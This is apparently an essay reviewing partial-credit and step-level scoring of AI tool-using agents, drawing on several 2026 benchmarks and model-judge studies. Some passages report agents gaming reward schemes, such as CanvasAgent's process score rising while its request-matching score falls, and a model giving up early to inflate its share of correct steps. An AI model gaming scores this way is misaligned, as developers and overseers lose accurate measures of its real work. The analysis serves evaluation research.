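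There is also some evidence that partial credit picks up differences among failed runs. Qin and colleagues compared runs with and without a written procedure to help the agent. In 879 pairs, both runs failed the official test, so pass-or-fail scoring shows no difference between them. On their checklist, the run with the procedure scored more than 0.10 higher in 20.9% of these pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%.

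That is roughly 184 improvements and 164 declines, so the procedures made little difference overall to these failed runs. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation, since an agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice. Reading the failed items could still be worthwhile if a procedure consistently helps on one kind of task and hurts on another.

### Points without progress

A more serious objection to partial credit is that an agent can earn points without getting closer to the goal. The clearest evidence comes from training, where a model is rewarded for its score and can learn over many attempts which actions earn points.

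Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, trained a small model to find tools, plan how to use them and then call them. They rewarded the correct format, a plan whose calls respected the dependencies between tools, and a successful final result. The reward for planning counted only to the extent that the final answer was good. These are the results of removing parts of the scheme:

| Reward during training | Tasks completed on ToolBench | Tasks completed on API-Bank |
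|---|---|---|
| Full scheme | 49.7% | 24% |
| No reward for planning | 44.6% | 18% |
| Planning rewarded whatever the final result | 40.6% | 20% |

On ToolBench, rewarding plans regardless of the result was worse than not rewarding them. Yue and colleagues explain that a plan can be internally consistent and still omit a tool the task needs. On API-Bank the order was reversed, but by only one task out of 50.

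*CanvasAgent* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an agent that creates and edits images. When the researchers removed the rewards for the final image and kept those for the process, the judge's score for the trained agent's process rose from 0.849 to 0.907, but its score for matching the user's request fell from 0.869 to 0.320. Removing the process rewards instead lowered the request-matching score to 0.421. Credit for intermediate steps therefore helped this agent learn, provided the final image was rewarded too.

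Some behaviour raises a partial score by accident, even on a benchmark that nobody trains on, where models have fewer chances to exploit the scoring. Among the five models whose runs Fan and colleagues labelled, Qwen3-4B-Instruct completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on difficult tasks, which left it less time to make mistakes. Dividing by the number of steps the task requires, instead of the number the agent took, would remove that advantage, but someone would have to decide that number.

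### When the rubric rewards the wrong thing

Some rubrics go wrong because their rules don't fit every task. Zhu and colleagues use a language model to judge whether an agent's trajectory is reasonable, and its score makes up 0.2 of the total reward. They instruct the judge to give a zero to any run with exactly one tool call, even if the final image looks good. They reason that such a run shows no checking or refinement.

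The agent has a tool for mirroring an image. If a user asks for a mirrored photo, one call is the right answer, and a second would at best be a check. Yet a run with only one call could earn at most 0.8. The rest of the process score, which counts for 0.4, comes from a program that checks whether the calls are valid and doesn't apply this limit.

The rule causes less trouble in the data it was written for, because most of those tasks need several tools. It would be a bad fit for the team's own training demonstrations, about 69% of which involve a single tool. The published results also suggest that the judge may not have applied the rule consistently. An early version of the agent averaged 1.32 executed calls per task but got an average trajectory score of 0.576. If runs with one call always scored zero, an average score that high would be very hard to reach, unless many of the agent's calls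 failed to execute.

ToolTurns, by Gholami and colleagues, has the opposite problem. It scores the quality of each conversation on five aspects with fixed weights: 0.30 for correctness, 0.20 each for consistency, relevance and efficiency, and 0.10 for adaptability. The judge must give full marks for efficiency to an agent that never used a tool, "even if tools should have been used".

This rule exists because the relevance score already gives zero to an agent that needed tools and used none, and the rubric tries not to penalise the same fault twice. But the other aspects are lenient as well. If an agent asks a sensible clarifying question and then answers from memory without claiming to have looked anything up, it can get full marks under the written rules for everything except relevance, for a total of 0.80. Seven of the nine models averaged less than that.

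GPT-5.4-mini ranked first on both the combined score (0.817) and efficiency. It made 3.6 tool calls per conversation, the fewest of any model, and handled 28.3% of opening requests without calling a tool. It met only 44.3% of those requests. Overall, it met 56.3% of requests, ranking eighth out of nine models.

In one conversation, a user wanted the features of the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool returned a list of brands that stopped at Lenovo, before reaching Samsung. GPT-5.4-mini kept requesting the list, gave up three times, and scored 0.925 for quality. Claude Opus 4.8 said that the database wasn't working and described the phone from memory. It scored 0.60 for quality, although the other judge found that it had met all three requests. Neither quality score is obviously right. Opus gave the user an answer, but the quality judge had no tool result to check it against. GPT-5.4-mini didn't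 make anything up, but 0.925 is hard to defend when the user got no information about the phone.

Changing the weights doesn't solve this. If all five aspects counted equally, Opus 4.8 would lead GPT-5.4-mini by 0.002, which is too little to mean anything. If efficiency didn't count, Opus would lead by 0.013, and GPT-5.4-mini would still be second. Critics of partial credit point out that the weights are somewhat arbitrary, but the larger problem is that most of the aspects measure how tidy a conversation was.

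### Does partial credit change the rankings?

In ToolTurns, Gholami and colleagues scored the same runs in several ways. The models ranked in almost the same order by the share of requests they met as by the share of conversations they completed, with a correlation of 0.97. The quality rubric had a correlation of only 0.23 with the share of requests met.

A score for requests met gives partial credit, since an agent can meet one or two of the three. It probably agrees with whole-task scoring because each request is a small task whose result the user cares about. The quality rubric also gives partial credit, but for things like making few calls and staying consistent, which an agent can do without helping the user. With only nine models, neither correlation is precise, but the gap between them is large.

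Crediting the use of reference tools can also change how systems rank. Yue and colleagues report both the share of reference tools that each system used and the share of tasks it completed in up to two attempts. Across the 17 baseline systems in their ToolBench results, the two rankings correlate at about 0.44. ToolOmni used more of the reference tools than any other baseline, at 39.1%, but completed only 26.2% of tasks. The baseline that completed the most tasks, a GPT-4.1 agent that makes calls in parallel, completed 55.5% while using 28.9% of the reference tools.

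Some of that gap must come from runs that reached the goal using tools outside the reference, which this kind of credit still penalises. A developer who chose between these systems by tool coverage would have picked one of the less successful ones.

### How reliably can models judge a step?

Rubrics and checklists often depend on a language model to decide whether each step was right. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models on this against their human labels. The models had to label every step in a run as correct, neutral or wrong, and identify the first error or report that there was none.

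| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

The best judge is not far behind the human experts, who agreed with each other on 89.1% of steps. A separate group of annotators, who worked without a model's suggestions, agreed with the final labels on about 84%. The judge models date from early 2026 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

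On BFCL, about three-quarters of all steps were correct, so a judge that approved everything would get a step score of about 75%. Fifteen of the 20 models scored lower. Finding the first error is a better test, since a judge can't do well by approving everything when most runs contain a mistake.

Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two judges in detail and found that both approved too many steps. The judges had most trouble with neutral steps, such as a reasonable search that finds nothing, and often marked them as correct. Whether such a step was useful may become clear only later in the run. When an agent makes extra lookups, a model judge is therefore more likely to give too much credit than to mark a sensible call as an error, while the reverse is true of reference matching.

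*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives judges a task that looks easier. In each of 984 cases, the judge sees a run up to a certain point and chooses between a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. Guessing would score 50%, but many of the open models, and models trained to grade steps in mathematics or web browsing, struggled to get above 55%. Skill at grading mathematics evidently doesn't carry over to grading tool calls.

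Proprietary models did much better, but the test may favour them because two of the models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, also helped select the cases. Li and colleagues used these two and Gemini 3 Flash to check the cases, keeping those where all three preferred the supposedly correct action and dropping those where all three rejected it. A check of 100 cases found 96% agreement with human judgement, so most of the answer key is probably sound, but the selection still favours cases where these models agree with it.

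Small models improved when Li and colleagues trained them on such choices, but some of the gains were specific to the training data. Two versions that learned by imitation lost 20.4% and 13.6% of their performance on unfamiliar benchmarks, while a version that learned by trial and error also improved on those benchmarks. Fan and colleagues also trained a judge on 800 of their labelled runs, and its accuracy on 200 others rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

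A judge can also approve a step when the evidence shows it was wrong. Qin and colleagues took 218 checklist items that their judge had marked as satisfied and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its verdict to "no" for 73.5% of the items and abstained on a few more, but it still approved about 22%. This kind of error, such as an order for 1,500 shares instead of 150, matters most.

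Judging whether an agent succeeded seems to be easier than judging how well it worked. In ToolTurns, the model's verdicts on success agreed with people's at 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the five aspects of quality, agreement was 0.53 on a similar scale. People also find progress hard to rate. When annotators rated overall progress for Qin and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.47 on a comparable scale.

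Success judges also make mistakes, particularly when they trust the tools too much. In one ToolTurns conversation, a user asked what 11:00 Central Time in September would be in Pacific Time. The tool failed to account for daylight saving time and returned 8:00. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 9:00, but the judge failed it for contradicting the tool.

### Predicting full success

Step scores can help identify a successful run. Fan and colleagues had agents attempt each GAIA question eight times, then used different judges to choose one attempt per question. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode as the judge, choosing an attempt it predicted would succeed gave the right answer 56.6% of the time. Choosing among those attempts by their share of correct steps raised this to 64.2%. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, which would make the gain four questions. Adding step scores improved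 the results for all five judges, though for two of them the gain was a single question.

This concerns attempts by an agent that already succeeds fairly often. A developer might also want to know whether a model that fails a task today but gets a high partial score will soon complete it. Neither these experiments nor the ranking comparisons test that. Researchers could test it with old results by checking whether the tasks with the highest partial scores were the ones that the next generation of models completed.

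Whether partial credit measures capability better probably depends on where agents fail. If mistakes are spread evenly over the steps, a rising partial score means the agent is getting more reliable and should complete more tasks. If every run fails at the same hard step, the partial score may stay high for a long time while the number of completed tasks stays the same. For example, an agent that always finds the right share price but always gets the order wrong would score 0.75 on the share order task, and so would every later version until one learned to place the order.
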